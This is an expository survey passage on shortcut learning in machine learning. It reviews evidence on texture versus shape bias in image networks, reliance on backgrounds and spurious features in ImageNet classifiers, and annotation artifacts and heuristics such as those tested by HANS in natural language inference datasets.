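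Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the original experiment. Style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture receives more evidence for the texture's category. Finally, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

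Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths away fine surface detail but mostly preserves edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks labelled the altered pictures. The table gives accuracy as a share of what each achieved on the untouched photographs.

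| Observer | Texture reduced | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

On this test, both the network with basic training and people relied most on local shape, although people performed far better without it. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the apparent texture bias in the original experiment was actually this reliance on local shape.

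Their method has weaknesses too, some of which they acknowledge. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling squares creates false edges that could cause errors unrelated to the missing shape. Most of the photographs were also ones a ResNet-50 had labelled with the highest confidence. These may contain more cues than the network needs, which would make losing any one cue look less serious.

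### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

A simple model shows how one network can seem to rely on texture in one test and shape in the other. Suppose a network gives points to each category, and a category usually needs at least 3 points to beat the others. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the network gives "cat" 4 points for shape and 5 for texture. If researchers remove the texture, 4 points remain, and if they remove the shape, 5 remain. The network answers "cat" in both cases, so the removal test shows that it can do without either cue as long as the other remains.

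Suppose the test image now has a cat's shape and an elephant's skin. The shape gives "cat" 4 points and the texture gives "elephant" 5, so the network answers "elephant". If every image in the test works this way, the network's shape bias is 0%. If shape had been worth 6 points, the shape bias would have been 100%, and the removal test would have given the same result. A forced choice shows which cue is stronger, but not how much stronger it is or whether the network needs that cue.

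The tests can also disagree because they divide the picture differently. Suppose that 4 of the 5 surface points come from small pieces of contour and only 1 from fine texture. Smoothing the picture removes that 1 point and leaves 8, so the network still answers "cat". Shuffling small squares destroys the overall shape and the small contours, leaving 1 point, and the network fails. The removal test now shows heavy reliance on shape. But style transfer copies the small contours along with the fine texture, so the elephant skin still outscores the cat shape 5 to 4, and the conflict test records a texture bias.

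*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a cue predicts the label from its "availability", which is roughly how easily a network can pick it up. It shows that a network can rely on a more available cue even when another cue predicts the label better.

A removal test has a further problem, which is that its result depends on how much the researchers remove. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that nobody can directly compare an amount of blur with an amount of shuffling. They therefore measured how much each distortion blurs the boundaries between categories, using a fixed set of image statistics that doesn't depend on the networks under test. If J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage is

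$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{distorted}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

At equal levels of damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from blurring images, which reduces texture, than from warping them, which disrupts shape. This suggests that the CNNs depended more on texture than on shape.

This reverses the 2025 result, but matching the damage may be only part of the reason. Jiang and colleagues also used different distortions. They warped pictures instead of shuffling squares, and used an ordinary blur instead of a filter that preserves edges. In their preliminary test, before any matching, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from the blur. Ordinary blur also damages shape. Burgert and colleagues measured that it left 66% of the shape information in a picture, while the edge-preserving filter left 80%. Some of the accuracy loss from the blur may therefore have been due to missing edges.

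Kim and colleagues re-examined the conflict images and found that many were hard to recognise and that people often disagreed about which textures they showed. When CNNs could answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues made a new set of pictures that each show either a shape or a texture, and scored networks by how high they ranked the correct label. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's score, compared with 0.77 on the old images. But the new set used ten categories chosen for their distinctive shapes, such as clocks, and ten chosen for their distinctive textures, such as strawberries, so an even split was more likely than with a random selection from ImageNet.

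Other researchers still treat the texture bias as established. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) proposes a network design that reduces ResNet-50's texture bias from 55% to 30%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks classified its own conflict images mainly by texture, and that guidance from language during training shifted them towards shape. The original claim that these networks favoured texture on conflict images still holds, but it is much less clear how far they need texture to label ordinary photographs.

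### Whether fur is the wrong thing to track

Even a network that relied entirely on texture would be responding to something real. Cats have fur because they are cats, while a background such as grass has no such connection to the animal standing on it. A feature that responds to cat fur could reasonably count as a core feature, since fur is part of what a typical cat is like.

A biologist would identify a cat by its ancestry, which usually produces both the shape and the fur. Neither feature makes something a cat, since a bronze statue can have a cat's shape and a shaved cat is still a cat. Relying on fur alone is therefore mistracking at most, and partial tracking may be a better description. The network is right about most cats but may misclassify a shaved cat or a fur coat.

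In other cases, texture is even closer to what the network is meant to recognise. When a network recognises a crowd of bottles, it has recognised the right object, although the original experiment would count its answer as texture. In satellite images, many labels are for things that look like textures from above, such as fields and residential areas. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for classifying satellite images relied on texture more than those for everyday photographs or medical images.

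The conflict images also lack the well-defined answer that a good shifted test needs, since a cat's outline filled with elephant skin is neither a cat nor an elephant. The 96% score for people measures how they respond to these images, not how often they are right. The repainted photographs are better evidence of a shortcut, because a lemur in brushstrokes is still a picture of a lemur, and the standard network usually failed to identify pictures like this.

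Texture is therefore hard to classify in any count of failures. In 2018 it looked like a clear case of networks using the wrong cue. By 2026 ResNet-50's texture share had been measured at 78%, 55% and 49% on different sets of images, and whether texture was the wrong cue at all was open to dispute. Other well-known examples might also change category under a different test, which would affect any overall rate.

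Shape bias measures a network's answers, not its features, so the percentages are also not failure rates. A network with a texture bias of 78% might still contain many features that respond to shape, as Hermann's results suggest.

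## Backgrounds and companion objects: three counts across ImageNet

A network that relies on pasture to identify cows is a clearer case of mistracking than one that relies on fur to identify cats. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger three photographs of cows. It labelled the cows in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a beach scene, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another seaside photograph, its closest label was "mammal".

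Three photographs are only an anecdote, but Beery and colleagues also ran an experiment with camera traps, which automatically photograph passing animals from a fixed spot. They trained a network to recognise coyotes, bobcats and other animals at ten locations in the American Southwest. It was wrong on 19% of new photographs from those locations and 41% of photographs from nine other locations in the same region. When the researchers cropped each photograph to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, so moving to a new location still more than doubled the error rate. Besides scenery, the locations differ in lighting and camera type, and a little background remains inside the box.

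In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them into other scenes. They used nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet was right 82% of the time when the new background came from the object's own category, and 76% when it came from a random one. For a ResNet-50 trained on the nine categories alone, the figures were 90% and 76%. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects covered up, reached 40% to 50%, where guessing would give 11%.

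Two other figures from this work are easier to misread. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's category. That is the worst case from a large stock of backgrounds, and a typical background fools the network much less often. They also report that networks needed the background for about 35% of images, meaning that the network labelled the original photograph correctly but failed when the same object appeared in a random scene. A random scene can mislead a network as well as remove useful cues, so the network might have labelled some of those objects correctly against a plain background.

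Image models still rely on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects into 1,137 scenes and tested 35 models, including vision transformers and models trained on captions. Accuracy fell steadily as the scene became less related to the object, by 9 to 19 percentage points from the most related scenes to the least. When the researchers removed the object and filled the gap with synthetic background, six representative networks still predicted the missing object's label 13% of the time, out of 1,000 possible labels. The steady decline depends on how relatedness is measured. The researchers derived their measure from the weights of image classifiers, and the curves had different shapes when they used the meanings of the label words instead.

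They also looked inside one vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. In some of its mistakes, many patches individually pointed to the correct object, but the final answer was wrong. Like shape bias, error rates do not show how many of a network's features are spurious, so finding that out requires examining the features themselves.

### Labelling features one at a time

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, devised a way to do this. A ResNet-50 ends with a layer of 2,048 neurons, each of which is a feature. To score a label, the network multiplies each feature's value by a weight for that label and adds up the results. Singla and Feizi defined the importance of a feature for a label as its average contribution to that sum:

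$$\text{importance}_{i,j} = w_{i,j} \times \bar{r}_j(i)$$

Here w is the weight of feature j for label i, and r̄ is the feature's average value over the training images that the network assigns to that label. Suppose, for "drake", a water feature averages 3 with a weight of 0.5, while a feature for the bird's head averages 2 with a weight of 0.6. They contribute 1.5 and 1.2, so water ranks higher. A feature with a large weight that is almost never active for drakes would rank low.

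Singla and Feizi inspected the five most important features for each label. They chose features only for being predictive, as an estimate of the failure rate requires, whereas an earlier method had picked out features associated with the network's errors.

It is difficult for people to see what a feature responds to in an ordinary network, so Singla and Feizi used a robust network, which is trained on images that an algorithm has subtly altered to make it fail. The neurons of such networks more often respond to things people recognise. For each feature, crowd workers saw the five images that activated it most, a heat map of the responsible region, and copies of the images altered to make the feature stronger. The altered copies could settle doubtful cases. For example, one heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, but strengthening the feature brought out the wires.

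Five workers then judged whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as spurious for that label if at least three chose "separate object" or "background", and as core otherwise. Singla and Feizi define core features as those that are always part of the object, but in practice the workers judged location. A feature for cat fur would count as core, so these counts don't depend on the dispute about texture. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the counts can also miss cues with no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender.

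The study began with 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, mostly ones that several networks classified unusually well or poorly. With five features per class, that gave 1,160 class-feature pairs. Workers judged 160 of these pairs (13.8%), from 93 classes, to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the top three, so including lower-ranked features would probably have raised the percentage.

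Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) repeated the procedure for the other 768 classes in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, and workers judged 468 of 3,840 pairs (12.2%) spurious. Across ImageNet, they report 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000 (12.6%), in 357 classes. (The two parts add up to 628, but the difference is too small to matter.) In 15 classes, all five features were spurious.

The researchers also asked workers whether each feature's heat maps marked the same thing across a larger set of images. The workers said yes for 96% of the core pairs but only 87% of the spurious ones, so the spurious labels are somewhat less dependable. After excluding every pair that failed this check, 547 of the remaining 4,763 pairs (11.5%) are spurious.

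### The hummingbird feeder and a stricter count

Many photographs of hummingbirds show a feeder. A network might use the feeder only to become more confident about a bird it has already detected, much as a person would. The problem is worse if the feeder alone is enough to produce the label. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the label when the object is absent. They tested four networks on photographs of feeders with no hummingbird, and all four classified these as "hummingbird". The networks did so even when there were bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet label.

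An ordinary test would rarely expose this, because feeders in ImageNet appear with hummingbirds. About 15% of the training photographs for "hummingbird" show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one.

To search for harmful features across all 1,000 classes, Neuhaus and colleagues looked at combinations of neurons. For each class, they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the combinations whose contributions vary most from one training photograph to another. The network's score for class k on a photograph x is then a sum of contributions from these components:

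$$\text{score}_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

Each component l often corresponds to a subgroup of the photographs. For "hummingbird", one of them picks out the pictures with feeders.

For each class, the researchers took the 128 components with the most variation. A program made a picture for each component by starting from a plain grey square and altering it only to raise that component's contribution. The researchers kept the ten components whose pictures the network labelled most confidently as the class. If the picture for a "hummingbird" component shows a feeder and no bird, and the network confidently labels it a hummingbird, the component is probably harmful.

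A machine-learning researcher then examined the ten components for every class, which took about 13 hours. A component counted as spurious only if the generated picture showed mainly something other than the object, the five training photographs with the highest values showed that same thing, and the heat maps fell mostly outside the object. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked them and rejected 15, which left 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

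| What people inspected | Inspected | Spurious | Share | Classes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five neurons in each of 232 classes (2021) | 1,160 | 160 | 13.8% | 93 (40.1%) |
| Five neurons in each of 1,000 classes, including the row above (2022) | 5,000 | 630 | 12.6% | 357 (35.7%) |
| Ten components in each of 1,000 classes (2022) | 10,000 | 322 | 3.2% | 233 (23.3%) |

### Why one count gives 12.6% and another 3.2%

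The larger denominator explains only part of the difference. If only the first five components in each class had been inspected, even all 322 would make up just 6.4% of the 5,000, which is still below 12.6%.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the criterion. Singla and colleagues counted any feature that responds mainly to something outside the object, while Neuhaus and colleagues counted only those that could also trigger the label on their own. Neuhaus and colleagues also applied their method to the robust network from the earlier counts, examining five components per class and judging them by Singla and colleagues' weaker standard. They report finding more spurious features than Singla and colleagues did, so their lower total does not mean that their method is worse at detecting such features.

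The voting rules also affect the counts. A majority of five people can decide a case by three votes to two, so similar cases can come out differently. For the class "groom", four of the five neurons responded to much the same thing in much the same photographs, but the workers judged three of them spurious and one core. Neuhaus and colleagues required both of their labellers to agree, but the second reviewed only the 337 components that the first had marked. The second labeller could remove false alarms but could not recover anything the first had overlooked among the other 9,663, so the resulting count is more likely to be too low than too high.

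The "groom" neurons also show that a count of single neurons can include the same cue several times. The components are less repetitive because the method forces each one to vary independently of the others. This helped with "hummingbird", where the five most important neurons all responded to similar pictures and the earlier count missed the feeder.

Neuhaus and colleagues later assembled test photographs for 100 of their harmful cues, one per class. Singla and colleagues had reported no spurious feature in 46 of those classes. A harmful feature should also meet their looser definition, so these are omissions, and 357 probably undercounts the affected classes. If the earlier count missed 46% of affected classes across ImageNet, the true number would be about 660. That estimate is very rough because the 100 classes were not a random sample, but it suggests that neither search came close to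 finding every affected class. How far these percentages apply to predictive features in general depends on how similar other features are to these.

### The same cues in other networks

All three counts used robust networks, which are unusual and not very accurate. The network used for the first two counts labels only 58% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 81% for a well-trained ordinary ResNet-50. If its spurious features were unique to it, we could learn little from the counts about the networks people use.

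Singla and Feizi tested this by adding visual noise to the regions the features had marked. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95% of the drakes in their set. Noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered its accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered it by more than 41. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

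Noise is an artificial test, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that showed the cue without the object. They searched a collection of 9 million images and kept 75 for each of 100 cues. Two people had to agree that the cue was present and the object absent, and at least two of four networks (three of them ordinary) had to give the wrong label. Because the researchers chose photographs that some networks had already mislabeled, the set can't be used to estimate how often a cue such as a feeder misleads networks in ordinary use, but it can be used to compare other networks.

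For each cue, Neuhaus and colleagues calculated the probability that a network rates a random photograph of the real object as more likely to deserve the label than a random photograph of the cue alone. A network that ignored the cue should score close to 1, and one that could not tell the two kinds of photograph apart would score 0.5. Every network trained only on the standard ImageNet collection scored well below 1, whatever its design. The researchers conclude that the problem comes mainly from the training photographs.

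Larger training sets reduced the problem. The table gives average scores over the 100 cues for three designs. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 labels.

| Network | Standard ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then standard ImageNet | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

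The extra labels may matter more than the extra photographs. In ImageNet-21k, bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own labels, so a network trained on it loses accuracy if it calls every feeder a hummingbird. Networks first trained on 2 billion captioned images scored 0.912 at best, no higher than the better networks that started from ImageNet-21k. Scores in the middle column are also lower than those in the last one, so some of the benefit disappeared when training went back to the 1,000 standard labels.

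A network can also score high and still make many errors. One of the stronger networks scored 0.93 for "quill", where the cue is handwriting, yet it labelled more than 70% of the pages of handwriting "quill". The score depends only on how the network's probabilities rank the images. If the network gives real quills a probability of 0.9 and handwriting 0.6, it ranks every pair correctly but still mislabels the handwriting.

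The result for "puck" was worse, with the network labelling all 75 cue-only photographs "puck". A hockey puck is tiny in most pictures and sometimes out of sight, so the training photographs mostly show players and the edge of the rink. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck looks like. Its "puck" score seems to track ice hockey instead.

Neuhaus and colleagues also reduced the reliance directly, by preventing the components they had marked as spurious from raising a label's score. In their own robust network, the average score on the cue-only photographs rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell by only 0.6 points. This confirms that the marked components contributed to the wrong answers. The improvement was much smaller for the best networks, typically less than 0.01. A component found in one network has to be matched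 to an approximate counterpart in another, and the stronger networks also had less room to improve.

Researchers disagree about whether a network's design affects how much it relies on spurious cues. Singla and colleagues compared 42 networks by adding noise either to the object or to everything else, and concluded that vision transformers relied on them more than convolutional networks did. Neuhaus and colleagues tested networks on real photographs and saw no clear pattern like this. The two tests may measure different things, since a network's reaction to noise depends partly on how robust it is to noise in general. Singla and colleagues adjusted for this, but the adjustment may be incomplete.

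### Newer audits and newer models

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer, Berend and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a second network that can compare images with text. The researchers wrote descriptions of valid and spurious cues for each class, and the software calculated how closely these matched the images that activated each neuron most strongly. They examined an improved ResNet-50 on 26 ImageNet classes. In every class, some of the neurons the network relied on responded to spurious or background cues, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

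That makes 26 out of 26 classes, compared with 357 out of 1,000 in the earlier count. The later network is not necessarily worse, because Dreyer and colleagues considered all the relevant neurons in the final layer of features, while the earlier count stopped at five per class. Examining more neurons makes it more likely that at least one is spurious. Spurious features that contribute little individually can still add up. For "ox", the network used features for palm trees, carts and Indian people, all common in its photographs of oxen. The network's "ox" score easily separated generated pictures showing just one of these from pictures of real oxen. But when a generated picture combined all three without an ox, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time.

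In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models. They used a language model to suggest cues for each object, and an object detector to find the photographs in which each cue was most and least evident. They then asked each vision-language model whether the object was in the picture, and kept the cue that made the biggest difference for each class. They used the same 100 classes as the cue-only photographs.

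The newest model tested, a small version of Qwen3.5 from 2026, recognised objects 97% of the time when the cue was present and 83% when it was not. It falsely reported absent objects in 19% of photographs with the cue and 2% of those without. The bird feeder appeared again, as the strongest trigger for false reports of a "bird" by an older model, LLaVA. Warning models about the specific cue made little difference.

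These results show that the problem extends to models trained very differently from the classifiers in the original counts. They do not update the 12.6% figure, because Hosseini and colleagues kept only the strongest cue per class and measured answers rather than features. The models they tested are also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

### One mountain feature and six labels

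Singla and colleagues describe one neuron that was important for six classes and appeared to respond to mountains. The workers judged it spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", and core for "mountain", "valley" and "volcano".

In a photograph of a bare Alpine ridge with no animal or skier, the mountain feature is highly active and raises the scores of all six labels. This is correct for "mountain" but a mistake for "ibex", because the network uses the ridge as evidence of an animal that is absent. In both cases the feature has correctly responded to a real mountain. The only difference is how the label relates to mountains, since a label such as "volcano" usually names a mountain, while "ibex" names an animal that often lives on one.

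The feature therefore counts as six pairs, three of them spurious. The 12.6% is a share of such pairs, so it does not mean that one neuron in eight responds to nothing real.

The other 87.4% of pairs were rated "core" because the feature responds to part of the object, but this does not show that the feature tracks the property named by the label. The mountain feature is core for "volcano", but it responds just as strongly to a mountain that has never erupted, so a network that relied on it alone would label Mont Blanc a volcano. A drake's head is part of a drake, but a feature that responds to duck heads in general would not separate drakes from females.

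A spurious feature can be good evidence. Singla and colleagues mention the flame on a lit match, which counts as spurious for "matchstick" because it is not part of the stick. A flame can be so bright that it hides the match in a photograph, and a person, like the network, would then infer the match from the flame. That inference is reasonable for a small flame held between someone's fingers but poor for a candle or a gas ring. Its reliability depends on what else produces flames in the photographs the network will be given, and nobody can learn that by examining the feature.

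## Annotation artifacts in tests of language understanding

ImageNet's labels describe existing photographs, but in two of the most widely used tests of language understanding, people started with a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Their writing habits became cues to the label, and networks learned those cues.

Both tests are for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system reads a premise and a hypothesis, then answers "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. In one example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis that at least three people are on a loading dock is an entailment. The hypothesis that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family is neutral,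 and the hypothesis that she is taking no money for them is a contradiction.

The example comes from SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 pairs. Its makers showed photograph captions to crowd workers, who are paid to do short tasks online. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. MultiNLI, which has about 425,000 pairs, was built the same way, except that its premises came from more varied sources, such as fiction, letters and telephone calls.

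### Predicting the label without the premise

A person needs the premise to judge whether the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 54% and 52%, compared with 35% for the same baseline.

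The giveaway words reflect how workers saved effort. To write a sentence that had to be true, many replaced a specific word with a general one, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. For a neutral sentence, they added a detail or a reason, with words like "tall", "sad" and "because". For a contradiction, they used "no" or "nobody", or wrote that the people in the photograph were sleeping, since the captions mostly describe people doing things. "Cat" also pointed to contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

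The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's workers saw an example whose premise described two dogs running through a field. The entailed sentence mentioned animals outdoors, and the neutral one added a purpose by having puppies run to catch a stick. Gururangan and colleagues found the same words and the same kind of added purpose throughout the collection.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten collections. In some of them people only judged pairs that software had assembled, and in others software also derived the labels from older datasets. The table compares a network that saw only the hypothesis with always giving the most common label. (The MultiNLI figures are for its development set.)

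| Collection | Origin of the pairs and labels | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote the hypotheses | 69% | 34% |
| MultiNLI | people wrote the hypotheses | 56% | 35% |
| SciTail | people judged pairs | 67% | 60% |
| JOCI | people judged pairs | 63% | 57% |
| Add-one RTE | people judged pairs | 85% | 85% |
| SICK | people judged pairs | 57% | 57% |
| MPE | people judged pairs | 42% | 42% |
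| SPR | software adapted an older dataset | 87% | 65% |
| FrameNet Plus | software adapted an older dataset | 61% | 57% |
| DPR | software adapted an older dataset | 50% | 50% |

The gains were largest in datasets where people wrote the hypotheses. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of "Nobody" in SNLI, all in contradictions. Datasets where people only judged pairs seem to contain fewer cues, but they are also much smaller, so the network had fewer examples from which to learn any cues they contain.

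A network that succeeds without seeing the premise isn't always exploiting an artifact. Many hypotheses in SPR are claims that something in the premise was sentient, and the network correctly accepted this of "experts" and rejected it of "the campaign", so it had learned something true about both. In FrameNet Plus, by contrast, software had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, producing sentences such as "That is the road the system works". The network appears to have used bad grammar as a sign that the hypothesis did not follow.

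A network that sees both sentences could ignore the giveaways. Gururangan and colleagues tested three leading systems of the time. The best was right on 93% of the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and 73% of the pairs it had got wrong. Since 73% is far above the third expected by chance, that system must have used the premise too. Some of the gap may have a legitimate cause, because "animal" does follow from "dog".

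*Adversarial NLI* (2019) tried to remove the cues by having people write hypotheses that would fool a trained network. In the last two of its three rounds, a network given only the hypothesis scored about 42%, which is much closer to chance, but the same network scored only about 43% when given both sentences.

### Learning the annotators

The hypothesis-only classifiers had learned a real pattern. Each worker knew the label before choosing the words, so a word like "nobody" was good evidence that the worker was trying to write a false sentence. This is a case of mistracking, because entailment is a relation between two sentences, and the classifiers had learned the habits of the people who wrote one of them.

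*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) supports this explanation, noting that negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced training data but not in text people produce under more natural conditions.

Workers' writing habits could make a label predictable even if the label named nothing real. But logicians can often check entailment independently of what the workers wrote, which is how we know that the classifier had not learned it.

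### Three heuristics and the HANS test

Networks can also take shortcuts that use both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks were accepting any hypothesis that repeated enough of the premise. They built a shifted test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs covering three heuristics:

- **Lexical overlap** accepts any hypothesis made from the premise's words. It wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor".
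- **Subsequence** accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise. It infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- **Constituent** accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise. It infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

They tested four systems trained on MultiNLI. The best was BERT, a 2018 language model first trained on a large body of general text. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. HANS allows only two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

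| Heuristic | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Scores so far below chance mean that BERT consistently gave the heuristic's answer. The test is reasonable, since three people with training in linguistics averaged 97% and crowd workers averaged 76%, with similar accuracy whichever answer was correct.

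Training on MultiNLI does little to push networks beyond the lexical overlap heuristic. The training set contains 2,158 pairs where lexical overlap gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one, so the heuristic is right on 89% of these pairs. Crowd workers probably contributed to this imbalance. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and they suggest that workers often just deleted words from the premise.

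BERT probably had the information it needed to do better. Other tests had shown that it could tell a sentence's subject from its object, but it scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the two. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on every part of the test. But it may not have learned what entailment is. In one version of the experiment, the added pairs included passive sentences with invalid conclusions but none with valid ones. BERT then classified every valid inference from a passive sentence as invalid, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut.

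The collapse on HANS is specific to one generation of systems. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 model with more extensive pretraining, on the same MultiNLI data. On pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, BERT averaged 10% and RoBERTa 81%. RoBERTa still did badly where the subsequence and constituent heuristics fail, scoring 30% and 41% respectively, but BERT scored only 1% and 5%. Networks trained on the same labels can therefore learn different shortcuts, depending on their pretraining.

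### Whether every single-word correlation is spurious

The researchers discussed so far had to decide which cues were illegitimate. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a general rule that in tasks requiring language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader works out what the whole sentence means. They call a task a competency problem if no single word gives any information about the label. If there are two equally common labels, each word should appear equally often with both.

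They explain how real data departs from this ideal with a simple model of a biased writer. Imagine 100 sentences containing "amazing", of which 50 are positive and 50 negative. The writer finds the negative ones odd and discards a share r of them, which leaves

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{50}{50 + 50(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If r is 0, the word remains uninformative. If r is one half, 67% of the remaining sentences are positive. Collecting more sentences from the same writer doesn't change that percentage, but it does make the bias easier to detect, and Gardner and colleagues propose a standard statistical test for it:

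$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word is uninformative, which is one third for SNLI. Suppose 40% of a word's appearances are in contradictions. If the word appears 100 times, z is 1.4, which could easily be chance, but z rises to 14 if it appears 10,000 times. Gardner and colleagues were testing 28,000 words, so they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5.

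A very large number of words in SNLI exceeded the threshold, including "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" and "near" for entailment. A statistically detectable bias can be too small to matter, so the researchers also gave a trained network single words, with no other text, to check whether it had learned the bias. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it and the 50 least. The first group raised the network's probability for the label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

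They write that a network that uses such correlations has learned "something extra-linguistic, such as information about human biases". Recruiting more writers solves only part of the problem. If one person avoids "amazing" in negative sentences and another avoids it in positive ones, their biases cancel out. But biases that writers share, from their instructions or culture, remain no matter how many people take part. The same could be true when the labels are moral judgements.

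If Gardner and colleagues are right, any feature that predicts entailment from a single word is spurious, and the failure rate for such features is 100%. But that figure follows from their definition of the task, so it can't be treated as a measured rate.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that the rule treats very different features alike. Punctuation is irrelevant to whether a film review is favourable, so a good system should ignore it. Even an ideal reader has to use a negation word, but the word does not settle the label by itself, so they call it necessary but not sufficient. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, similarly contrasts the view that all single-word correlations have the same status with a causal view, on which a correlation is spurious when it has no direct causal explanation. He also points out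 that the rule depends on whether the units are letters, words or phrases.

I think both sides can be right, because they make different claims. "The dog is not asleep" follows from "The dog is running" and contradicts "The dog is sleeping". In a collection with equal numbers of such pairs, "not" would be useless by itself for predicting the label, as Gardner and colleagues require. Yet deleting it would reverse both labels, so a system that ignored it would fail, as Joshi and colleagues say. A network therefore needs a feature that responds to "not", but that feature shouldn't count directly towards "contradiction" regardless of the premise. As with the mountain feature, whether it is spurious depends on how the network uses it for a particular label.

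### Removing a cue and checking the answer

A correlation in the data doesn't show that a network uses it. UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automatically searches for cues, then tests whether a trained network depends on them.

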